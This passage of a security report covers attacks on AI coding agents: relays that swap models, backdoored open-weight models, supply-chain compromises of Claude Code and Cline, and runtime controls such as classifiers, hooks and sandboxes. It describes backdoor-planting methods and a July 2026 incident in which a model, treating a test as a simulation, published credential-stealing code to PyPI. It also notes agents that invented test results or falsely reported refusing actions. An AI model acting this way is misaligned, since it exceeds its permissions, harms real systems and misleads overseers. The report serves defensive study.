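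The developer would have seen nothing in their own Claude Code window, because the hidden processes ran separately. A list of the programs running on the machine would have shown the background service, and the extra use could have shown up in the account's records. A company's security staff could have noticed Claude Code running at odd hours, starting unusual commands, or sending far more data than it received. In a company where agents already run overnight, these signs would stand out only to someone who knew what was normal for that machine.

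According to Bazalgette, a standard access key could reach the stored files, but the credentials from an ordinary sign-in could not. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform. Bazalgette thinks exposure on other platforms depends on whether the provider offers text storage through the same service as its model, and whether customers can see what someone writes there.

### Cheap access to a different model

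The Darktrace test gave false orders to a genuine model. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, also deceived its victims about which model they were using. Anthropic says the group sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software installed a program that stole the customers' credentials for their real Anthropic accounts. The group sold these credentials to other resellers, who supply the wider trade in stolen access.

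The customers paid for a model they didn't get, and anyone who also had a genuine account handed over access to it. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the fake service offered downloads disguised as popular harnesses, including Claude Code. Those programs stayed on the machine and kept collecting credentials, so a victim who reset a stolen account soon lost the new login too.

A customer would find the substitution hard to prove. The requests never reach Anthropic, so it cannot warn the customer. Asking the agent which model it is would not help, because whoever runs the relay can rewrite both the question and the reply. Weak performance is a clue, but a good harness can hide some of a weaker model's faults, and even a strong model sometimes fails on hard problems.

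The most visible sign was the price, since a large discount usually points to stolen keys or a cheaper model. Customers might also have noticed activity on their real accounts when they weren't working. Many buyers of cheap access may not have looked closely, since some presumably suspected that it was stolen.

Anthropic reports only theft in this case. But a reseller who chooses the model can also return any tool call and see everything the customer's agent sends, which may include private code. Forever's test showed what a hostile server can do from that position.

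### A backdoor in the model's parameters

People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware avoid resellers, and no outsider can redirect their requests, but an attacker may have tampered with the model before they downloaded it. A backdoored model behaves normally until it reads a particular trigger, then does what the attacker trained it to do.

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50 and ran the model through a coding agent. According to slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the model handled every request normally until it received one trigger phrase, which made it steal credentials. The harness needed no changes because the model stole the credentials through an ordinary tool call.

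Several other researchers got similar results with little effort. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes backdooring a very small model, also with an unchanged harness. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the company Semgrep, needed about an hour, less than $100 and ten poisoned training examples, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Her model wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker take over any computer that ran it, rather than attacking its user directly. A careful reviewer could at least have found that flaw.

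These tests all used extra training, but Microsoft showed that an attacker doesn't need it. Its technique, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small units that make up a model, so that they respond to a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example the trigger was a change of date, so the attacker didn't have to send the model anything to activate it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) says that the altered model passes ordinary safety tests and that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use the technique.

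An attacker might also plant the backdoor in the model's pretraining data. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. Larger models were more susceptible, and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. For a large commercial model, 0.1% of the training data is an enormous amount of text for an outsider to plant, so the more worrying result is that the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%.

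How easily a backdoor can be detected depends on how the attacker planted it. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits to a model's parameters when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparison with the original. Ordinary retraining changes parameters broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few of them. The comparison would be less useful for a model whose makers had removed its refusals, because a backdoor added by retraining could be hard to tell from that advertised change. If the poison was in the original training data, there is no clean version to compare with.

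An attacker with access to the parameters of a model that a company keeps on its own servers could make an edit like Lazarus. Microsoft warns that a compromised account or storage system could provide that access. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, adds poisoned datasets as another possible route for tampering, which could affect a company that downloads clean parameters and then retrains them on somebody else's examples.

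A user would notice nothing before the trigger appeared, and normal testing would probably find nothing. Once it appeared, a user with permission prompts on would have one chance to refuse the command, but most of Anthropic's testers let a dangerous one through. A sandbox that blocked unknown network addresses could keep stolen credentials from leaving the machine even if the user approved the command. These limits can still work as intended because the harness is genuine and only the model is hostile.

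## Signed builds and what they prove

A permission prompt protects a user only if the harness showing it is genuine, which the user can't tell from the screen. To detect an altered copy, the user has to check the program file against something only its maker could have produced. Publishers developed ways to do this long before coding agents existed.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and pins

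A hash is a fixed-length number that a public formula produces from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, gives a 256-bit number whatever the file's size, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different number. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so nobody can realistically build a second file with the same hash as a given one. Someone who knows the right hash can therefore download the file from anywhere and check that it hasn't been altered.

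The hard part of checking a download's hash is knowing what it should be. If the publisher posts the hash on the same page as the download, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature ties a file's hash to a secret that only the publisher holds. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the publisher multiplies two prime numbers to get N. It publishes N and another number, e, and uses the primes to calculate a number d, which it keeps secret. To sign a file with hash h, it computes s = hᵈ mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can then compute sᵉ mod N, which equals h because of how the publisher calculated d.

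For example, the primes 3 and 11 give N = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 are a valid pair of exponents. If the file's hash is 4, the signature is 4⁷ mod 33, which is 16. A user computes 16³ mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Making a new signature requires d, and working out d means finding the two primes. That is easy for 33, but real publishers use numbers hundreds of digits long.

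The user also has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, signed by an organisation the user's computer already trusts. Apple issues certificates to Mac developers and scans their programs for known malware. Commercial certificate companies check the identity of Windows developers.

None of this connects a program to its source code. Reviewers of an open-source agent read the source, but users run a package that somebody built from it, and the builder could have added something to it. A provenance attestation links the two with a signed record of which source code and build system produced the package with a given hash.

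Version pinning means recording the exact version of a program to install, ideally by its hash, so that the installer refuses any other. A pin protects against later changes, but it doesn't make the chosen version safe, and it keeps out security fixes until someone updates the pin.

If the maker of an open-weight model has published a hash of the original, a user can also find out in seconds whether a downloaded copy differs from it.

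### One release, from publisher to user

Suppose a company publishes an open-source coding agent through npm and uses the strongest checks available there.

1. A developer at the company changes the source code, and the site that hosts it records the new version under its own hash.
2. An automated release job on the site's build servers turns that version into a package and computes the package's hash.
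3. The build service gives the job a short-lived token that contains the names of the repository and the job. The job uses the token to get a temporary certificate and signs an attestation that links the package's hash to the source version.
4. The job sends the package and the attestation to npm. npm checks the token against the repository and job that the company registered in advance, then signs the package's name, version and hash with npm's own key.
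5. A user asks for the agent. The installer downloads the package, computes its hash and stops if the result differs from the hash npm lists.
6. A cautious user, or a tool acting for one, checks npm's signature and the attestation, and confirms that the repository really is the company's.

The arrangement between the release job and npm is called trusted publishing. It replaces an older arrangement in which the company holds a long-lived publishing token, a secret that works for anyone who has it.

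The installer compares the hashes automatically. Users have traditionally had to check the signature and attestation in a separate step, so they are most likely to skip the most informative check.

Anthropic signs the macOS and Windows versions of Claude Code and publishes a signed list of hashes for its releases. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* lists the official sources as an installation script on Anthropic's site, the package managers Homebrew and WinGet, and extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors. Anthropic has deprecated installation through npm.

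The automatic checks differ between these routes. Homebrew and WinGet compare a download with a hash in their own catalogues. macOS checks the signature when a user first opens a program that a browser has downloaded. Developers often install agents from the command line, though, and command-line tools usually don't mark their downloads for this check. A user who runs an installation script trusts whatever the web page returns. Help Net Security reports that the security company Push Security searched Google and found cloned Claude Code installation pages that delivered malware. A cloned page supplies its own script, so any check in Anthropic's script never runs.

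Microsoft signs the extensions in its Visual Studio Marketplace, and VS Code checks the signature when it installs one. Microsoft's terms limit that marketplace to its own products, so editors that other companies have built on VS Code's open-source code, such as Cursor and Windsurf, rely on Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. The registry checks each extension for names that imitate another publisher's, exposed passwords and known malicious code before publishing it, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026). These checks can catch a bad upload, but they can't protect a file after it has left the registry.

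### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a program came from whoever holds the private key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the program behaves well. The Claude Code release that exposed its own source code in March was genuine, and so were the versions in which Check Point found three flaws. An older version's signature also stays valid after the publisher fixes its flaws, so an attacker who can install software on a machine could replace the current version with a genuine older one and exploit those flaws.

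Proof of a package's origin offers little assurance if the user doesn't know the publisher. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security evaluation whose isolation had failed, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that mentioned a nonexistent Python package. In its reasoning, the model treated the situation as a simulation. It opened an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published credential-stealing code under the missing package's name. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Every copy would have matched the hash that PyPI listed, because nobody tampered with the package after the model uploaded it.

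A signature on the program file also doesn't cover the files that the program reads. In the MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE intrusions, the attackers only needed to change Claude Code's settings. These include the model endpoint's address, so a signed harness can send its requests to any model.

### Five attacks

In five attacks from 2026, how much signing would have helped depended mostly on which part of the route from publisher to user the attacker controlled.

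| Attack | Scale | What the attacker controlled | What signing would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware posing as leaked Claude Code, April | Three malicious repositories confirmed | Only the attacker's own repositories | Very little, because many victims wanted an unofficial copy |
| Altered Claude Code extension, 29 October | At most 5,000 Cursor users in about 11 hours | The cache of Cursor's marketplace | Stopped it, if the editor had checked a signature the attacker couldn't make |
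| Cline 2.3.0, 17 February | About 4,000 downloads in about eight hours | A stolen publishing token | Revealed it through a missing attestation; npm's own signature would have made no difference |
| UNC6780's packages, 11 May | 84 malicious TanStack releases, plus other publishers' packages | The genuine release process | Nothing, because the attestations were valid |
| Plugin flaw, disclosed in September | Four coding agents affected | A plugin's repository | Stopped it, if the agents had checked the pinned hash |

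### Copies that Anthropic would never have signed

Attackers began using the Claude Code leak within about two days. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories with related names that were created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that three of them distributed malware. The rest may have been copies of the code, commentary or undetected traps. One program in the malicious downloads stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions, and another let the attackers route their traffic through the victim's computer.

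The people behind the downloads had probably been active since February, using the names of more than 25 software brands as bait, and Claude Code was a convenient new one. When GitHub removed a repository, they opened another account and started again.

Signing would have done little to protect someone who believed the advertisement for an unlocked copy. Anthropic would never sign one, so the victim would have expected the signature to be missing from a harmless fork as well as a malicious one.

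Some victims may have wanted the ordinary program, since Trend Micro says the malicious repositories also came up in searches for "Claude Code download". Checking for Anthropic's signature would have exposed the fake to these people immediately, though anyone who knew to check would probably also have known where to find the real download. Trend Micro advises organisations to approve particular sources for AI coding tools and refuse the others. This would help both groups, since employees wouldn't have to recognise the fake.

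### A genuine listing with an altered file

The October attack is a much better case for signatures, because the victims did everything right. They installed or updated Anthropic's official extension in the Cursor code editor, through Cursor's own marketplace.

The attack began at Fireworks AI, which ran models for Cursor and exposed an access key that Cursor had given it. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key opened a store of records from coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of the records still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools.

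On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of the extension directly into the cache, the store of ready-made copies from which the marketplace serves downloads. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, notes that the copies went out under Anthropic's real identifier. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) gives the period as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says at most 5,000 people requested the affected versions that day, so fewer may have received them.

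The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security, it added a login key for the attacker, opened a tunnel from the victim's machine to the attacker's server and tried to restart itself after every reboot. The code also sent back the names of up to 40 stored variables that looked like passwords or access keys, which would have helped the attacker choose which machines to explore first. Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most Windows and Mac computers because it needed administrator rights that the extension normally lacked. The rest of the extension appeared to be Anthropic's normal code, so a victim could have kept using Claude Code as usual.

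Phorion, the security company that found the altered copy, first reported that it was on Open VSX. Cursor says that nobody compromised Open VSX, and Microsoft confirmed that its own marketplace and npm never distributed the altered packages. The attacker replaced the file after the last point at which Open VSX could have checked it.

Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, argued that "checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real" and that defenders should watch what an extension does. He is right about the name, which anyone can copy, but a signature is harder to copy. The attacker controlled a storage location, but there is no sign that they had a signing key belonging to Anthropic or Open VSX. If the editor had required a signature from either, the altered file should have failed the check.

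Cursor's editor evidently accepted the file, so either it didn't check for such a signature or the check depended on something the attacker could also change. Who signs the file also matters. If Cursor's marketplace had signed whatever was in its cache at download, the altered extension would have carried a valid signature. A signature made by Anthropic before the file left the company would have protected against tampering at any point after that.

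The editor also has to check the signature before it runs the extension's code, because uninstalling the extension doesn't remove the login key or the tunnel. A user who discovered the bad signature a day later would still have had an infected machine.

### A stolen token and a hijacked release job

On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline's command-line program on npm. The Hacker News reports that it stayed available for about eight hours and that users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. The harm was small because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start OpenClaw's background service, but the thief could have installed anything.

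The npm registry accepted the release as genuine because it was published with Cline's token. The registry listed the package's hash, so the hash check in each user's installer would have passed. npm's signature proves only that the file is the one npm received.

Attestations could have revealed the problem, because the thief published with a stolen token rather than through Cline's release process. If Cline's earlier releases had carried attestations, a user who required a valid one would have rejected the package. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, advised users to watch for packages that suddenly lack their attestation, which suggests that installers don't reject them automatically.

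Cline revoked the token and switched to trusted publishing, which uses short-lived tokens. Plate also recommends disabling the old kind of token altogether, because a stolen one would otherwise still work.

Short-lived tokens might not stop an attacker who can run code inside the release job, which is probably how the thief got the token. Shortly before the attack, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that prompt injection through a bug report's title could take over the agent that sorted Cline's reports. Someone controlling the agent could then corrupt a cache that the nightly release job would later reuse, and so run code inside that job, which held the publishing token. The Hacker News says the unknown attacker followed this route.

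UNC6780 showed this on a larger scale three months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group identifies UNC6780 as TeamPCP, the criminal group that had compromised the gateway program LiteLLM in March. On 11 May, the group published dozens of malicious packages over about six hours. Wiz's *tanstack and other packages compromised in supply chain attack* says the first belonged to TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, one of which is downloaded about 12 million times a week. Packages associated with the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath followed.

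SLSA (2026), a project that sets provenance standards, explains how the attacker took over TanStack's releases. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack, and an automated process ran the attacker's code inside the trusted repository. That code corrupted a cache that the genuine release job later loaded. Inside the release job, the code took the job's short-lived identity token from memory and published directly to npm, skipping the conditions that normally decide whether the job should publish.

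The result was 84 malicious packages with attestations that listed the correct repository and release job. For npm's purposes, these details were true because the packages did come out of that job. An attestation records where a build happened, but it does not show whether everything the build used was clean.

A signature check doesn't stop an attack like this. Rebuilding the package from its public source and comparing the result with the published package could expose it, because the malicious code came from the cache, not the project's source. Few users could do this, and it only works if building the same source twice gives identical files. Publishers could also stop their release jobs from sharing a cache with jobs that run strangers' code, which would have blocked this particular route.

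Infosecurity Magazine summarises Google's warning that the group's malware, since released as open source, also puts files in the hidden folders where projects keep material for AI coding assistants. Other attackers can now copy the method. Trent describes a separate intrusion, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September, in which an attacker hijacked a developer's AI assistant so that it recommended a poisoned package. A self-copying program then spread through about 100 of the victim company's internal repositories and poisoned a package published under that company's name, so a check of the package's origin would still have identified the right company.

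Delaying updates is a cruder defence that would have worked against several of these attacks. Cline's bad release lasted about eight hours and Cursor's altered extension about 11, so a company that installed only versions at least a few days old would have avoided both. Waiting also delays real security fixes. A rule that always selects the newest version, like the one in the *YUL* experiment, would have chosen the malicious release during those hours.

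### A pin that nobody checked

Plugins extend a coding agent with new tools and instructions. Some marketplaces review a plugin and pin it to the reviewed version, using the hash that identifies that version on the code-hosting site. If the author later adds something harmful, users should still get the reviewed code.

In September 2026, AIR Security disclosed that this protection didn't work in four major agents. Trent describes the flaw, called Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version from the repository but never checked that the code it received matched the pinned hash. An attacker who controlled the repository could make it return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

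Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore have replaced a harmless plugin already in use with a malicious one without any action by the user. Trent mentions no real attacks that used the flaw.

To fix the flaw, the agent has to compute the hash of the code it received and compare it with the pin, as package installers already do. AIR Security reported the flaw in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed their agents. Anthropic released its fix in version 2.1.179 by mid-July, at most about six weeks after the report. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR Security published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to another product, Antigravity.

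Even when a pin works, its protection depends on how well the pinned code was reviewed. The security company Snyk examined agent skills and found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of them. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Snyk also counted problems such as exposed passwords, which can be honest mistakes.

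More than half of the 157 malicious skills came from a single attacker who imitated known brands. Signatures tied to verified company names would work quite well against that attacker, because the fake skills would lack the companies' signatures. Signatures would not stop a malicious skill whose author doesn't impersonate a known company.

### Who can insist on a signature

All of these checks help only someone who wants the genuine program. In situation A, the attacker owns the machine and may prefer an unsigned fork. A Mac or Windows computer might warn that it can't identify the publisher, but the attacker can dismiss the warning. Anyone can build a fork of Codex from its public source without OpenAI's signature. Signing doesn't limit this attacker unless a provider can require proof that a genuine client sent each request, which is a separate problem.

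A signature check is binding when someone other than the user enforces it. An administrator can set up an allowlist of approved programs, and the operating system then blocks everything else. Windows has this built in, and companies can install similar tools on Macs. On a machine set up this way, the fake Claude Code from April would not have started, even if an employee had tried to run it.

An administrator can approve programs by hash or by signer. A list of hashes is strict, but someone has to update it with every release, and Claude Code's version number rose by slightly more than one a day between the end of March and mid-July. Approving everything with Anthropic's signature is far less work, but it also allows genuine old versions with known flaws unless the administrator sets a minimum version.

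Developers' machines are the hardest place to apply an allowlist. Many agents, including forks, consist of scripts in languages such as JavaScript or Python, which run through a general-purpose program called an interpreter. Developers need the interpreter for their ordinary work, so the administrator has to approve it. A basic allowlist then checks only the interpreter, not the script it runs. The Python rewrite of Claude Code's leaked source would therefore pass. The altered extension in Cursor would have passed too, because it ran inside an approved editor.

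Developers also constantly create new programs, which are unsigned until release. If the allowlist blocks these programs, developers can't test their own work, but if it exempts local builds, it also exempts any fork a developer builds locally.

A company can avoid part of this conflict by treating the agent differently from the developer's other tools. It can provide a virtual machine with one approved build of the agent and keep company source code and passwords only there. A developer could still run a fork on their own laptop, but the fork couldn't read that code or those passwords. This approach depends mainly on controlling what any program can reach, and much less on recognising an altered one.

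## Enforcing permissions at runtime

Runtime enforcement means checking an agent's actions while it works. Many of the checks vendors offer are part of the harness, so anyone who replaces the harness also removes them. A virtual machine's limits, by contrast, are checks that apply to any program running in it, so a company that keeps its code there with one approved agent doesn't have to recognise every altered copy of that agent.

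### A standard from 1972

The usual standard for judging such checks dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would be running programs they had written themselves. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. Most defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a "malicious user" who had a genuine account and wrote a program to get round the controls. A hijacked coding agent is in a similar position because it runs commands with its user's access.

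The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In a coding agent's row, the entry for the project folder might be "read and write", while the entry for the developer's private keys would be blank.

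Anderson sets three requirements for the monitor:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson argues that if the monitor lets some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security system and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. The mechanism must be small enough to check fully, because otherwise nobody can certify it.

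Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the period. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but lifted that limit whenever the operating system did work for the program. The whole operating system could instead be treated as the monitor, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to check, and testers had already broken into it several times.

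Coding agents have the same difficulty. Only a fraction of the more than 512,000 lines in Claude Code's leaked source decide permissions, but a fault elsewhere in the program could affect the permission code. The table applies Anderson's requirements to seven layers of control, and counts replacing the harness as the most thorough form of tampering.

| Layer | What it checks | Survives replacement of the harness? | Can people verify it fully? | Who administers it |
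|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and prompts | Actions that the harness recognises | No | No, they are part of a large program | The user, within any managed policy |
| Classifier | Most actions that no rule settles | No, because the harness has to act on the verdict | No, it is a language model | The provider; users and administrators can adjust it |
| Hooks and managed policy | Whatever the harness passes to them | No | A hook can be short, but the harness that runs it is not | The organisation's administrator |
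| Operating-system sandbox | File and network access by the programs inside it | Only if something other than the harness starts it | The sandbox's rules, but not the whole operating system | Whoever starts the agent, ideally an administrator |
| Virtual machine | Everything that programs inside it can reach | Yes, if the whole harness runs inside | Its settings, but only part of the software beneath | An administrator or a cloud provider |
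| Limits on outgoing traffic | Every connection that takes the controlled route | Yes, if they sit outside the agent's machine | The list of destinations | The network administrator |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Every request to the service that accepts them | Yes, because the service does the checking | Depends on the service | The owner of the service |

### How rules and prompts fail

The best evidence on rules and prompts comes mostly from accidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between 2024 and 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 describe confirmed damage, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing harm.

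Where the reports gave enough detail, the agent had overwritten something in 44% of cases, deleted something in 39% and leaked a secret in 17%. About 42% of the cases involved files outside the project. Users could not fully undo the damage in 40% of cases. Afterwards, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

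Most reports had more than one cause. In 168 reports, the model made a mistake, ignored an instruction or followed a planted one. The harness contributed to 226. In 130 reports, it had no rule for the damaging action, or its rule was too loose or too strict. In 77, its rules covered its own file tools but not shell commands, which caused 65% of all the damage in the collection. Rules that leave out shell commands don't meet Anderson's requirement that every access goes through the monitor.

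Users contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, they had turned off permission prompts or approved them without reading, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Strict rules can also lead users to turn off protection entirely, as some did when Gemini CLI blocked all access outside the project and agents couldn't install the software they needed.

These reports come from people who chose to complain in public, so they don't show how often agents do damage. They are better evidence of how the controls fail. Better permission prompts would have fixed only some of the cases, because in many the harness had none to show.

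### Automatic approval

Anthropic's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place, catches far more dangerous commands than people who have stopped reading what they approve. Anthropic gave it the same dangerous commands that its paid testers had mostly approved, and it blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and let through only six that a tester had refused. Its block rate stayed the same as sessions got longer.

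The classifier did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted during employees' work, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

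The classifier has a fast filter that checks every action it receives and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the review cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because users would go back to the mode without prompts if the agent stopped every few minutes.

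Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, later evaluated the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%, and the improvement held on a set that Anthropic had never seen.

Codex has a similar reviewer. In Trajectory Labs' tests with planted instructions, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from about 19% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the classifier on, but almost none had succeeded without it.

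Anderson warned against reading too much into such results. Developers can fix the flaws that testers find, but finding none does not show that the system is secure.

Anthropic also says that the classifier "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every prompt carefully.

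The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on Claude Code's automatic mode. According to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed the report as merely informative. The company described automatic approval as a convenience that relies on a best-effort classifier, and said that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on outgoing traffic. It does not expect the classifier to catch a determined attacker who builds an attack from steps that each look harmless.

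That is a fair description of what a classifier can do, but users may not see it that way. Anthropic has made this mode the default and advertises how many more dangerous commands it catches than people do. Someone who reads only the announcement could easily mistake the mode for a boundary.

### Hooks and managed policy

A hook is a program, supplied by the user or the company, that the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop, such as before each tool call. A hook that runs before a call can block it and send the model a message explaining why. Gertler and colleagues say that mandatory checks need hooks or some other control outside the model's discretion.

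The check that blocked outdated versions of third-party software in the *YUL* experiment was a hook. Sharma and colleagues also tested it on an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which first chose an outdated version in 54 runs and ended on the newest in 52 of them. They describe the design as a guarantee, but a hook that runs every time can still miss cases its programmer didn't think of. Five runs across the two agents didn't end on the newest version, which they attribute to unusual cases in how software environments resolve versions.

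Anthropic's *How we approach security* advises organisations to enforce their standards through managed settings and use hooks to record or block changes to settings during a session. This could catch an agent that loosens its own controls one step at a time. Administrators can also turn off automatic approval, or list actions that the classifier must refuse even if an employee asks for them.

These controls work only if the harness runs the hooks and reads the policy, and a fork may do neither. Attackers can also use hooks, as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE did to make Claude Code download a backdoor.

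### Limits outside the harness

An operating-system sandbox comes closer to a reference monitor because it checks what a program does, however the command was written. Claude Code and Codex normally start their own sandboxes, so a fork of either can leave that step out. If an administrator's launcher starts the sandbox first and runs the harness inside it, the sandbox restricts a fork as much as the original.

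Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail, only Codex and Cursor turned their sandbox on by default. Both offered to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside it. Developers need some way to get blocked work done, but this option leaves the decision to a person who may be approving every request.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anderson considered two ways to build a secure shared system, one of which used a small control program to give each user a separate virtual machine. Anthropic similarly runs each coding session in its cloud in a separate virtual machine, which it reclaims after a period of inactivity. The agent has limited network access by default and can push code only to the branch it is working on.

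These limits apply only in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic says that companies running such sessions on their own infrastructure are responsible for isolation, traffic and credentials. With Anthropic's Remote Control feature, the user also works through a web page, but the agent runs on the user's own computer rather than in a cloud machine.

Limits on outgoing traffic can keep stolen data from leaving. They can also stop an altered harness from switching to another model, because the harness can reach only the addresses on the company's list. They work best when enforced on equipment that the agent's machine can't reconfigure. Data can still leave through an allowed address, and in Darktrace's test the stolen file left through Anthropic's own.

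A short-lived, narrow credential allows one kind of job for a limited time. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the agent never holds the user's real GitHub token. It holds a limited credential, which a separate relay exchanges for the real token when the agent needs to reach GitHub. A replaced harness could misuse the connection during the session, but it could not steal a general token. Of all the layers, this one holds up best when the harness is replaced, because the service that accepts the credential checks it on its own computers.

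Broad credentials have already contributed to security breaches. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network and gave it administrator credentials. The agent ran there for two months and sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The paper also describes the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The attackers compromised one developer's machine, used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers, and took a software deployment token that gave them access to the service that authorises payments. A token that could deploy only one unrelated project would have been far less useful to the attackers.

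The outer layers have flaws too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that network isolation failed during their own security tests, so administrators have to keep these layers up to date.

### Testing the controls one at a time

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* is the most careful attempt so far to measure what each control adds. For its 23 tasks, Zhu and colleagues planted attacks in the files, instructions, tools, stored knowledge or outside services that an agent would encounter while working. The user's request was always legitimate, and the agent could always finish the task without falling for the attack.

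Two sets of automatic checks determined the results. One tested whether the agent had done the work, and the other tested whether the attack had taken effect, for example by looking for a deleted record or a secret that had reached the attacker's server. The researchers relied on these traces because an agent may report refusing an action that it carried out. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each in a fresh container, for 2,500 runs in all, with GLM-5.2 as the underlying model.

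The table combines results from the harnesses in which the researchers could switch a control on and off. They tested each control on its own tasks, so the results can't be used to rank the controls.

| Control | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks that succeeded, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
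| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

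Controls disrupted more honest work when that work and the attack needed the same thing. Network isolation caused 162 previously successful work checks to fail, and 161 of those required the network. In one task, the agent had to download a package, and installing it also sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both. Allowing only the official package source would probably have disrupted less work, though a malicious package from that source could still do harm on the machine.

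The list of blocked commands improved the agents' work by stopping attacks that damaged it. Without the list, some agents copied a secret signing key into the report they were writing, and the report then failed its checks.

Controls with the same name could have very different effects in different harnesses. Limits on file locations cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Codex's setting works through its operating-system sandbox, which probably explains much of the difference. Gemini CLI accounted for all the lost work on untrusted projects because it refused to start.

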